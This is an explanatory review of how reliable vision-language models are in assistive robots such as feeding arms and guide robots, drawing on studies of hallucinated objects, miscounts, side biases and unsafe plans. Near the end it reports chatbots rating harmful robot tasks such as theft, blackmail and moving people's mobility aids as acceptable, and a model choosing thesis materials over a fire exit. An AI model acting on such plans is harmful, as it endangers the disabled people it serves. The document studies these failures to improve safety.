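# Reliability and verification of vision-language models in assistive robots

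## What does a vision-language model do in an assistive robot, and what would make it reliable?

An assistive robot helps a disabled or older person with daily tasks, such as eating, walking a route or fetching objects. Many research versions now contain a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers add one because they cannot program in advance for every plate of food, corridor or phrasing of a request. A VLM will produce some answer in all these cases, but it may be wrong. How much an error matters depends on what the model does in the robot and on what checks or limits its output before it can physically affect the person.

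### The robots, and which of them people can buy

Feeding arms bring food from a plate to the mouth. The best documented one on sale is Obi, from the American company DESĪN. Users typically control it with switches. CU Denver's *A Seat at the Table* describes a man who chose a food compartment with a switch behind his head and brought the spoon to his mouth with another by his right arm. Someone else prepares the food. At Wright State University, where students can borrow an Obi in the dining halls, staff cut up pizza and chicken so that the spoon can pick them up. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lists only Obi and Neater Eater as still on sale, while *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) also lists the Mealtime Partner.

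A wheelchair-mounted robot arm travels with its user and can help with more than eating. Fairman cites a study in which people with severe impairments of both arms used this kind of robot arm to eat, drink and do other daily tasks. The FEAST robot, a research system that uses VLMs to identify the food on a plate, can also be mounted on a powered wheelchair.

Guide robots lead blind people along a route, and most are research systems. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) describe a robot dog that uses a language model to interpret requests and talk to the user, and a separate planner to choose routes. A human operator controlled the robot's movement during the user study. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 75 navigation aids for blind people. Robotic companions made up 7.3% of the solutions, and no system of any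 kind had got past medium technology readiness, roughly the laboratory prototype. Prelaunch's *Pre-order* page offers a commercial guide device, Glide, that steers around obstacles and describes scenes. In June, a British customer, Charli-Jo (2026), reported in the forum post *It looks like Glide really is going to launch* that the first manufactured units were coming off the line, but that delivery to Britain was delayed.

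Assistive robots also include mobile and humanoid home helpers. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, described 1X's humanoid robot NEO as open for preorder at $20,000 or $499 a month, with American deliveries planned for 2026. NEO has a chore mode for jobs such as folding laundry, so however it is marketed, it is an assistive robot for someone who cannot fold laundry.

### From a picture to a sentence, and from a sentence to a movement

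The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) reduces almost every VLM to three steps: encode, reason and decode. A visual encoder first cuts the photograph into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers called a visual token. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each word or word fragment in the written request also becomes a list of numbers. A language model then processes the two sets together, so when it processes the word "chicken", it can use information from the squares that show something brown at the edge of the plate.

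The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

The symbol v stands for the visual tokens, and t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ for all the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training makes these probabilities a good guide to what the picture contains, but no step compares the finished sentence with the plate. If brown lumps beside potatoes were nearly always chicken in the training images, the model will also give "chicken" a high probability when the lumps are breaded tofu. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement that the input does not support.

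A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot movements directly. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways of doing this. Engineers can divide the range of each quantity the robot controls into numbered bins, and the model picks a bin the way it would pick a word. For example, if the gripper's height can vary by 30 centimetres and there are 100 bins, each bin covers 3 millimetres. Alternatively, the model can generate continuous values, such as joint angles or speeds, which gives smoother and more precise motion but makes training more demanding.

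In many robots without a VLA, a VLM chooses from a set of ready-made skills, and ordinary control software carries out the choice. A program can read the name of the chosen skill, such as "scoop", and reject it before the robot moves. The raw output of a VLA is a stream of positions, which a program can test against limits on speed or reach, but it contains no skill name for the program to accept or reject.

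### Five jobs and one piece of chicken

A vision-language model in an assistive robot may do any of five jobs: recognise the scene, interpret the request, choose or control the action, speak to the user, and judge the outcome. Suppose a person who cannot lift a fork tells a feeding arm, "give me a piece of chicken". *SAVOR* (2025) describes a laboratory arm that can do much of this task. It picked food off real dishes with a fork, but the experiments did not go on to feeding a person.

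In the first step, recognition, the arm's camera photographs the plate and a VLM (GPT-4V) lists the foods on it, such as potato and chicken. A separate model outlines each item in the picture, and GPT-4V then rates each one from 1 to 5 for softness, moisture and viscosity. GPT-4V can get a name or a rating wrong, and a wrong name tends to affect the later steps because they use the list without checking it. A user who can see the fork heading for the wrong food may catch the error.

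Even a short request for chicken needs interpretation, because it doesn't specify which piece, how large, or whether the person wants one bite or more chicken until they say otherwise. The SAVOR arm avoids most of this ambiguity by taking an explicit order of foods from the user. The FEAST robot lets the user switch to a different bite before it proceeds, but it treats ten seconds without a button press as agreement, so the check works only for someone who can press in time.

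To choose an action, the SAVOR arm sends the VLM a description of the food and a record of how its fork performed in earlier trials. With nuts and a plastic fork, for example, skewering worked in none of five attempts and scooping in three of five. The VLM replies with one of six skills (skewer, scoop, twirl, dip, cut or push). Chicken nuggets make the choice harder because they firm up as they cool but hardly change in appearance. A comparison system that judged the food's properties from a single image failed to detect the change. The full SAVOR system also measures force at the fork, and after a failed attempt a smaller network uses that measurement and the camera images to correct the softness rating. In one trial, the arm tried to skewer a nugget, failed, and switched to scooping.

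Over ten dishes, the arm picked up 69 items in 134 attempts, a success rate of 51.5%. It got 53.2% of the items on the first try, 77.2% within two tries and 87.3% within three. The image-based comparison system succeeded in 43.8% of attempts and got 81.0% of the items within three tries. So the sense of touch helped, and so did repeated attempts, which are possible because the food stays on the plate after a miss.

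The robot can make a different sort of error when it speaks to the user. It may have to ask which piece of food the person wants, or say what is on the fork. A false statement causes harm through what the person does next. Someone with an allergy may accept a bite because the robot wrongly called it chicken. A blind person walking with a guide robot may step forward because the description left out a stair. The user's own judgement should be a safeguard, but in both cases it is based on the model's mistake.

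The last job is to judge the outcome, first whether the fork holds any food and later whether the person has taken the bite. If the robot mistakenly detects food on the fork, it brings an empty fork to the person's mouth, which is annoying. If it registers the bite as finished too early, the arm may pull back while the fork is still between the person's teeth.

After the robot picks up the food, it has to deliver it to the person's mouth, and this is the step where a mistake most directly affects the person physically. Even with the right piece of chicken securely on the fork, the robot can still deliver it while the person is talking or coughing. *WAFFLE* (2025) treats bite timing, the moment at which a robot should deliver the food, as a separate prediction problem and uses wearable sensors to solve it. The researchers trained their predictor on data from 14 people without motor impairments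 and later tested it with two people who have them.

A VLM's slowness limits what it can contribute at this point. On the SAVOR arm, detecting the foods took about 2.6 seconds, estimating their properties 3.7 seconds and choosing a skill 3.6 seconds, a total of almost ten seconds before the fork first moved. A model that slow cannot stop a fork in time when somebody turns their head. Faster and simpler parts have to do that, such as force sensors, limits in the control software and a fork that gives way.

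Errors across the jobs also add up. If each of the five independently succeeded 95% of the time, the whole request would succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real robots will do better or worse than this, because one wrong label can spoil several jobs at once, and a second attempt or an alert user can rescue a failing request.

### What "reliable" means

A reliable system does its stated job under stated conditions with a known and acceptable success rate. For a robot that uses a VLM, reliability covers several properties that people easily confuse.

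| Property | Meaning | How it could fail with the chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is right | The model labels tofu as chicken |
| Consistency | The same input leads to the same output | Two runs on the same photograph produce two different labels |
| Robustness | Performance holds up when conditions change | The labels are right in daylight and wrong under a dim kitchen lamp |
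| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right | Of the answers with 90% confidence, only 60% are right |
| Safety | The risk of harm stays acceptably low, including when the model is wrong | The fork advances towards a face that has turned away |

A model that always labels tofu as chicken is consistent but inaccurate. A VLM that picks its next token partly at random, which is a common setting, can be accurate on average and still give different answers to the same question. Robustness concerns distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or calibrated on and those it meets in use. Calibration matters when other software acts on the model's confidence. The SAVOR arm, for example, ignores a corrected food rating when the network's confidence in it falls below a threshold, which helps only if the network is wrong more often when its confidence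 is low.

Unlike the other properties, safety belongs to the whole robot and its surroundings. At 30 bites a meal and three meals a day, a feeding arm that handles 99% of bites correctly would still get about six wrong every week. Few people would mind getting potato instead of chicken, but if even one of those six errors pushes a rigid fork against closed teeth, the arm is unsafe despite its accuracy. The SAVOR arm is close to the opposite case. It failed in nearly half of its attempts, but the experiment defined failure as leaving food on the plate, which does little harm. This result doesn't show how safely the arm would approach a mouth.

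A designer should not simply trade success for safety, because a feeding arm that never moves is safe but leaves its user hungry.

### Checking against a specification, and checking against a life

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs in real use. A robot can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification omits something users need at mealtimes.

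Verification is manageable for an arm controlled by switches, because the designers can list the possible inputs (either switch, both or neither), write down what the arm should do after each, and test every entry. For validation, Fairman describes a one-week home trial of the third-generation Obi, designed partly to test whether the device met formally defined user needs. Fifty people enrolled and 42 completed the follow-up survey: 15 disabled users, 14 caregivers and 13 professionals such as occupational therapists. The disabled users rated Obi's usability at 82.8 on a scale where 68 counts as acceptable, and no injuries or malfunctions were recorded. This evidence is modest because the manufacturer ran the study and it lasted only a week, but it does come from people eating at home. Similarly, Charli-Jo will not count the Glide guide robot as a success until blind customers are making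 their everyday trips with it.

When the arm uses a VLM, the difficulty starts earlier, with the specification. The input can be any photograph of any plate together with any sentence, and nobody can list all the combinations. The correct output is also hard to define. The requirement "pick up the chicken when the user asks for chicken" is ambiguous if the meal is a curry, the chicken is a drumstick with the bone in, or two people's dinners are on the table. Someone has to judge what the speaker meant in each case, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. Spoken answers can also be worded in many acceptable ways, so a program that compares the robot's reply with a reference answer will reject good replies and accept some bad ones.

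Designers can specify narrower requirements around the model: the force at the fork must stay below a limit, the arm must stop when a sensor fails, and the VLM's reply must name a skill from the list. A program can verify the last requirement every time, but it will accept "skewer" for a cold nugget as well as a warm one. No rule about the form of the answer can determine whether skewering suits a particular nugget, so designers have to estimate the error rate from a sample of meals. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those meals resemble the ones people will actually eat.

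## What does the model get wrong when it describes a scene?

A blind person who asks a guide robot what lies ahead usually cannot check the answer, unlike a sighted user of a feeding arm, so researchers who study navigation for blind people have measured description errors in some detail. Most of their tests use still photographs, and many involve no blind people. The scores measure how often a model describes a picture wrongly, and only a few studies show what happens when somebody acts on the description.

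### Invented and missed objects

Suppose a photograph shows a pavement with a bollard and no bench. A model that mentions a bench has produced a hallucination, and a blind walker may make a pointless detour. If the model leaves out the bollard, the walker may hit it.

The usual explanation for invented objects, as for the tofu labelled as chicken, is that patterns from the training data outweigh weak visual evidence. A model may leave out an object because the object is so small or well hidden that the visual tokens contain little information about it, or because the description ends before mentioning it. These explanations fit how the models work, but they are hard to confirm in a particular case because the description doesn't show which part of the model caused the error.

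Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) built *GuideDog*, a dataset for testing such descriptions, from 22,084 images taken from videos that people filmed while walking through 183 cities. Following published advice for sighted guides, they decided that a good description should cover the surroundings, give the type, direction and distance of each obstacle, and end with a short instruction. To draft the descriptions, a detector looked for 80 kinds of object that matter to blind walkers, another model estimated how far away each one was, and a VLM turned the results into guidance, such as that a signpost is at 12 o'clock, four steps away. Three sighted annotators reviewed some of the drafts, rejected the unsuitable ones and corrected the rest, which left 2,106 human-checked descriptions.

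The researchers also made a 435-question multiple-choice test from 150 of the images. For each question, the model had to pick which of four objects appeared in the picture. GPT-4o answered correctly 74.7% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 65.7%, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision 87.4%. Each wrong answer combines both errors, since the model picks an absent object and misses a present one. But because the model had to pick one of the four objects, the test doesn't show how often it would include an absent object in its own description.

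These errors can also spread through training. When Kim and colleagues trained another open model, Qwen2.5-VL, on the machine-drafted descriptions, its score on these questions fell from 85.7% to 83.9%. They attribute the drop to objects that the drafting software hallucinated or misidentified, but it amounts to about eight questions and could be due to chance.

### Wrong counts

In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used less varied scenes than GuideDog's so that they could control them more closely. They fixed a camera in place and changed one thing at a time, such as the number of chairs, their positions, or whether a coat lay on a seat. Twenty-one scenes tested whether models could count chairs, judge which of two chairs was nearer, and tell whether a seat was free. Six models each answered the same question about each scene 100 times.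 The paper gives a total of 3,400 evaluations, which would be 100 for each of 34 scenes (these 21 plus 13 from a test of route guidance). That total seems to ignore the number of models, and the route test used fewer repeats.

| Model | Counting chairs | Nearer chair | Free seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 80% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76% | 78% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 57% | 20% |
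| GPT-4V | 58% | 78% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 67% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 44% | 62% | 22% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are too old to guide a robot maker's choice of model now. The counting score rose from 58% for GPT-4V to 94% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released less than a year later. The pattern of errors is more useful than the ranking, because 100 repeats can show whether a model gives varying answers or makes the same mistake every time. A new run would be needed to find out whether current models have similar weaknesses. Li and colleagues have published the images, but a newer model may have been trained on them.

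Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the clearest pattern. It counted one arrangement of three chairs correctly all 100 times. For another arrangement of three chairs it answered "two" all 100 times, and for five chairs it always answered "four". The software sampled tokens with some randomness, so the repeated answer means the model gave "two" almost all of the probability. If the model had even a 3% chance of answering correctly, it would have missed all 100 times only 5% of the time.

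The miscounts occurred in scenes with unevenly spaced chairs, where one chair stood directly in front of the camera or to the left. Nobody has shown why that chair wasn't counted. A VLM that answers with a number straight away generates it like any other word, without a separate step for counting the chairs one by one. This makes miscounts unsurprising in general, but it doesn't explain why a model miscounts some arrangements and not others.

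### When a vote over repeated answers fails

An engineer might try to reduce such errors by asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose the answers are independent, only two answers compete, and each reply is correct with probability p. With an odd number n of replies, the majority is correct with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

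where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. The single-answer scores below come from the two arrangements of three chairs, and the other columns apply the formula to them.

| Model and arrangement | One answer | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, first arrangement | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| GPT-4V, second arrangement | 28% | 6% | almost 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first arrangement | 0% | 0% | 0% |
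| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second arrangement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first arrangement, GPT-4V's answers averaged 3.41, which suggests a split between three and four, with the correct answer, three, slightly more common. A majority vote over repeated answers would therefore select it. On the second arrangement, its answers averaged 2.28, so it usually answered "two", and voting would make that wrong answer nearly certain. Voting removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones, so no number of repeats would correct Claude 3.5 Sonnet's blind spot on the first arrangement.

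A vote among different models can also fail if they share a mistake. On the first arrangement, GPT-4o always counted three chairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet always counted two and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always did. A majority vote among the three models would usually give the wrong count.

A second photograph from another position looks more promising, since rearranging the chairs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0% to 100%. The study kept its camera still, so it didn't test this. The result also shows a risk in methods that let a robot abstain when its repeated answers disagree, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

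### Wrong distance and wrong side

A single photograph does not record distance directly. Zandi and colleagues give the formula that many camera-based aids use to estimate it:

Z = H × f / h

The distance to an object is Z = fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's assumed real height and h is its height in the picture in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a chair that appears 300 pixels tall is 3 metres away if it is really 0.9 metres tall, but only 2 metres away if it is a child's chair of 0.6 metres. A VLM does not normally carry out this calculation, but it faces the same geometric ambiguity and has to rely on cues such as which object overlaps the other. Only testing can show how well a given model uses these cues.

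GuideDog includes 383 questions about depth. Each concerns two marked objects, and a model scores only if it correctly identifies both the closer and the farther one, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored 67.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 53.0%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 22.2%, no better than guessing, although it had been among the best at naming objects. Training on the drafted descriptions raised its depth score to 41.5%. Fourteen people also rated the models' written guidance for 86 images and gave every model lower marks for its information about obstacles than for its general description of the place.

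GPT-4o scored 67.1% on street scenes but almost perfectly on Li and colleagues' pairs of chairs. Part of the gap comes from the stricter scoring of the street scenes, which requires both halves of an answer to be right. A model that got each half right 82% of the time, independently, would score 67%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pictures, since a busy street is harder to judge than two chairs in front of a fixed camera.

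For the other models in the chair study, the answer often depended on which side the nearer chair was on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 77% of the time when the nearer chair was on the left and 12% when the researchers flipped the same picture. Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite bias, scoring 36% on the original picture and 77% on the flipped one. Flipping a picture doesn't change the distances, so the test is good evidence of a bias towards one side, at least for these pictures. The researchers attribute the bias to biased training data and poor alignment with the task, but they tested neither explanation.

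Some correct answers would still have been useless to a blind person, because the models identified the nearer chair by its colour.

*Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses* (Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to reach an object with and without a VLM. Five blindfolded participants did tasks such as grabbing a red bottle or reaching an empty chair among other objects. One pair of glasses used a detector that searches for the object the user names, and stereo tones guided the wearer towards it. The other was a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose built-in Meta AI describes the scene in conversation. Participants took an average of 53 seconds with the detector and tones, and 126 seconds with Meta AI.

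From an analysis of the transcripts, Zandi and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to spatial hallucination. In one trial, Meta AI directed a participant to the wrong side of the room, where the participant searched for about four minutes. They present the study as a comparison between local and cloud processing, but the two systems also guided users differently, and continuous tones might have worked better than spoken descriptions even if every description had been accurate. Blindfolded people also lack the orientation skills that blind people develop, and only one blind user tried the new glasses, in a grocery-shopping demonstration.

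A study with blind and visually impaired people supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues, 2026), participants tried to find a person in a room using NOA, a camera device worn on the shoulders. They succeeded in 62% of trials when a cloud model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described the scene, and in 79% when a detector on the device gave short directions. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither version was clearly faster. At least one author is affiliated with NOA's manufacturer. The success rates don't separate failures caused by wrong descriptions from those caused by delay or misunderstood instructions.

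### Free seats that are taken

A model can also misjudge what the visible objects mean. Li and colleagues asked models whether a picture contained a vacant seat, and told them that a seat with personal belongings on it or on its table did not count as vacant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered correctly for an empty chair, but never for the four scenes with either a coat or a laptop and backpack. Its overall score of 20% is what a program would get by always answering yes. GPT-4o answered correctly 95% of the time for one scene with a laptop and backpack, but only 7% of the time when the laptop was in a different position and the backpack hung off the chair.

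The test cannot distinguish a model that missed the coat from one that detected the coat but didn't apply the rule. The wording may also have contributed to the error, because the question required a yes or no before any details. A VLM produces its answer one token at a time, so a description of the coat would have come too late to influence the yes. Asking for the description first might help, though a model could still describe the coat and then offer the chair.

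The study's route test combined these skills. Five of the models gave step-by-step directions to a free chair in 13 classroom and office scenes, and two graduate students rated the 390 outputs from each model. GPT-4o handled obstacles correctly in 84% of outputs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82%, so even GPT-4o failed about one time in six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got the route right in 87% of outputs, despite its poor results on nearer chairs and free seats. A low score on a basic skill therefore doesn't necessarily mean bad directions, so a robot maker would have to test the complete task as well.

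### Unfamiliar objects

Homes contain things that rarely appear in photographs online, such as a spoon with a home-made grip. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Mearns and Cangelosi, 2025) tested a similar problem using a camera on a laboratory robot arm. Six models wrote short captions for photographs of ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects. The captions matched human descriptions less well for the printed objects than for the real tools. One model, BLIP-2, called a green plastic screwdriver a green hat.

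The researchers assume that plain plastic tools are rare in the training data. This is plausible, but the developers have not published all of that data. The comparison is also uneven because the real and printed sets contained mostly different objects. The real set included several pairs of pliers and the printed set several bolts, and bolts may be harder to recognise in any material.

Real tools caused errors as well. From three viewpoints, the model Gemma 3 described the same hexagonal wrench as an angled metal tool, a jagged blade and a curved pipe. In this case, a second view would at least have shown that the descriptions disagreed. An automatic scoring method might have missed the problem, because the scores from some methods in the study barely changed when captions were wrong. Tavella and colleagues dropped one of these methods, CLIP, after it gave similar scores to human and machine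 captions for both sets of objects.

### Text too small to read

Models often misread text because the image has lost detail. If the software shrinks a photograph of a kitchen counter one metre wide to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. A 3-millimetre letter on a medicine box is then smaller than a pixel, and no model can recover the dose from that image. The model can still output a dose, probably because its training makes certain numbers likely after the name of a medicine. Neither GuideDog nor the chair study tested reading, so neither gives an error rate for this.

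Many VLMs accept larger images by cutting them into tiles and encoding each tile, which preserves more of the small print. Li and colleagues warn that methods for handling different image sizes can disrupt the spatial relationships between objects. A change that helps a model read the medicine box could therefore make it worse at saying where the box is.

### Dark, blurred and badly aimed photographs

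Because of the way it generates text, a VLM will tend to give an almost black picture an ordinary description, as fluent as a correct one, unless training has made "I can't tell" a likely reply to such pictures. How often this happens depends on the model and its training, and measuring it requires testing the model on bad photographs.

Test sets tend to leave out poor images. GuideDog first used GPT-4o to remove frames that showed only sky or ground or had a blocked view. Its annotators then rejected 26.5% of the images they reviewed, for reasons such as unreadable frames, extreme angles and objects hidden behind others. This filtering makes sense for a dataset meant to teach good guidance, but the scores therefore describe performance on the better images. The chair study, which used a fixed camera, did not cover motion blur or changing light either.

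Evidence on lighting comes mostly from simpler systems. Zandi and colleagues describe a phone-based obstacle detector that found 92.6% of obstacles outdoors in daylight and did worse in low light, in rain and with motion blur. They also mention a hat-mounted VLM that recognised 90% of newly enrolled people and objects in good lighting.

Blind photographers also have to aim a camera at something they can't see. Kim and colleagues list VizWiz, a dataset of about 31,000 images taken by blind people, which developers can use to test a model on such pictures. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a trial of LifeInsight in which thirteen blind or low-vision people aimed a collar-worn or handheld camera and asked a cloud VLM questions in six everyday scenarios. Of the 78 attempts, 63 succeeded (81%), but this count doesn't separate failures caused by bad aim from those caused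 by wrong answers. A guide robot can aim its own camera, which should remove some of these failures, but it still has to work in dark corridors, and its steps can blur the picture.

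## What goes wrong when the model chooses or controls an action?

A robot can identify every object in front of it correctly and still do the wrong thing. It may misunderstand the request, choose an unsafe plan, treat someone differently because of a disability, or move badly because the camera has shifted. Researchers have studied these failures almost entirely with written questions, computer-generated images and simulated arms. They can use such tests to find a mistake and sometimes its cause, but not to learn how often a robot in someone's home would make it, or whether a force limit or an alert user would stop the robot first.

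### How a language model picks a skill

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a common planning method called SayCan. The robot has a list of skills, each with a short written description, and the software gives each skill a score:

score = p(description | request) × p(success | skill, situation)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, which combines two factors. The first is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as a response to the request. The second is an estimate of whether the robot can complete the skill from where it is now.

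Suppose someone asks for soup that has just come off the stove. If "bring the soup" gets values of 0.6 and 0.9, which are multiplied, its score is 0.54. If "wait for the soup to cool" gets 0.3 and 1.0, its score is 0.30, so the robot brings the soup. Because the formula has no term for harm, the risk of a scald affects the choice only if the language model's training has made waiting the more probable response.

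### Misunderstanding or ignoring the request

In *Before We Trust Them*, an AAAI symposium paper, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) told language models that a character faces north and then goes straight, turns left or right, or makes a U-turn, and asked which way the character ended up facing. GPT-5 was right in 82% of runs on the medium version and in all 100 runs on the hard one, which had longer instructions and irrelevant details. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that handles a complicated request will also handle a simpler one.

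A VLA, which outputs movements directly, can fail by ignoring its instructions entirely. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. One experiment changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the soup anyway. Another experiment gave the models no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on a group of object-handling tasks, and its performance dropped sharply only on long tasks with several steps.

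Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned fixed links from pictures to movements. This would happen if each training scene nearly always came with the same request, because the picture alone would then be enough to predict the movement. Such an arm appears to follow requests as long as people ask for what was usual in training, but someone who asked for tofu would get chicken if chicken was the usual request in that scene. A blank instruction is an easy way to test for this fault. If the arm still completes the task without a request, its earlier success was not evidence that it follows requests.

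### A simulated fire

The facing-direction test was one of six that Han and colleagues used. In two others, the models drew a route on a map made of typed characters, one with every square known and the other with some unknown. In two more, the models saw pictures from a moving camera and had to say which way the camera turned or pick the picture missing from a sequence. The sixth was a fire evacuation. Each model attempted each test 100 times, and in the text-only tests all 100 attempts used the same prompt.

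| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route, easy map | 100% | 80% | 66% | 100% |
| Route, hard map | 100% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Route blocked by unknown squares | 93% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Direction of a turn | 64% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Missing picture | 92% | 54% | 68% | 12% |
| Final facing direction, hard | 100% | 53% | 100% | 42% |
| Fire evacuation, hard | 100% | 98% | 67% | 100% |

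In the fire test, each model read a description of what lay in front, behind, to the left and to the right, and chose a direction. In the easy version, every model chose the exit every time. In the hard version, the person also mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit 67 times out of 100, the thesis materials 32 times and a server room once, which appeared only among the answer options. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the exit all 100 times.

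Han and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened safe behaviour that the older model had learned, but they didn't test this. But the newer model did far better on the hard map, so an upgrade can improve most results while making one dangerous mistake more likely. A robot maker who replaces the model would therefore have to run the safety tests again.

The fire test supports only a narrow conclusion. Repeating one prompt a hundred times measures how much the answer varies, but another wording might have produced no errors or many more. The models also weren't shown smoke or given a robot to move. The paper contradicts itself about GPT-4o, which refuses to answer according to the discussion but is listed at 98% in the results table. The test does show that mentioning something valuable can be enough to keep a model from choosing an exit. Because the exit was still Gemini 2.5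 Flash's most common answer, a majority vote over 11 replies would choose it about 88% of the time, which is too low for a blind person following a guide robot out of a burning building.

The zero scores on the map tests also need careful interpretation, because a route counted only if the model also reproduced the map exactly and listed matching coordinates. Some failures may have been formatting errors, although many of the routes did stop halfway. On the blocked map, a model could either assume that it could cross an unknown square or state that no route existed. Some of GPT-5's failures there included diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited. A simple program could catch a diagonal move by checking each step, but it would need a rule written by a person to prefer an exit to an office full of documents.

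In the turning test, most models performed at about chance level and often answered "right" whichever way the camera had turned. The researchers suggested that this happens because "right" also means "correct", but that is only a guess.

### Recognising a danger and acting safely

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests built at Google DeepMind to measure whether models understand physical danger. The tests are based partly on American hospital injury reports and include 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images, with human judgements as the answers. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must predict the most likely injury, its severity, and how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk.

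GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at identifying the type of injury. The best models scored only 74% at predicting the effect of an action and 66% at predicting how severe the injury would be afterwards. A robot needs to predict these outcomes before it moves, so a high score for recognising hazards is weak evidence that its plans will be safe.

GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. The models also had to give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. A fork moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 5 centimetres in that time. The test used recorded clips, so the timing error does not include the seconds a model may need to produce an answer.

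The image test concerns the robot's own limits. The model is given instructions stating, for example, that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms. It then points to the objects in a generated picture that the robot can safely handle. An answer counts as a violation if any point lands on an object that breaks the limits. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp that could not hold an unbalanced object steady, and all the major models chose unsafe places to grip the object. On a wheelchair-mounted arm, the same mistake with a saucepan could tip hot food into the user's lap.

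These percentages are not accident rates, because pointing at a heavy box is harmless and a force sensor could stop an arm from lifting it. Giving the models more computation before they answered generally reduced violations, especially for smaller models, but it also takes more time. The small, fast models that suit a robot generally did worse than the large ones. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 extra examples, which gave it a lower violation rate than any of the other models. However, they produced those examples in the same way as the test images, so the improvement may not carry over to photographs of a real kitchen.

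How researchers score safety affects how safe a model appears. Google's report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) described strong results on the first version of ASIMOV, which had models classify scenes and scenarios as safe or unsafe. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that yes-or-no answers and rule-following don't adequately test whether a model understands a hazard and decides safely. Its test has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a sequence of events. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, Google added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The ASIMOV-2.0 scores are for models from September 2025.

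### Taking away a mobility aid

Some plans are harmful in ways that hospital reports don't cover. Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a written description of a robot that could move objects and talk to people, then asked them to rate whether each task on a list was acceptable and how feasible it was. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. HuggingChat (running Llama 2) accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5) accepted eight, Gemini accepted three and Microsoft's Copilot accepted one.

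Removing mobility aids was the only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted, and the only one that Copilot accepted. The instruction was to move the aids into a corner, and it didn't mention the owners' permission. The chatbots may have treated this as tidying, although nobody tested that explanation. Someone who can't walk without a frame couldn't reach one left in the corner. Staff sometimes move walking frames for good reasons, such as clearing a path between dining tables, so a robot shouldn't always refuse. Azeem and colleagues argue that it should move them only with the owner's permission, which a robot that can talk could ask for.

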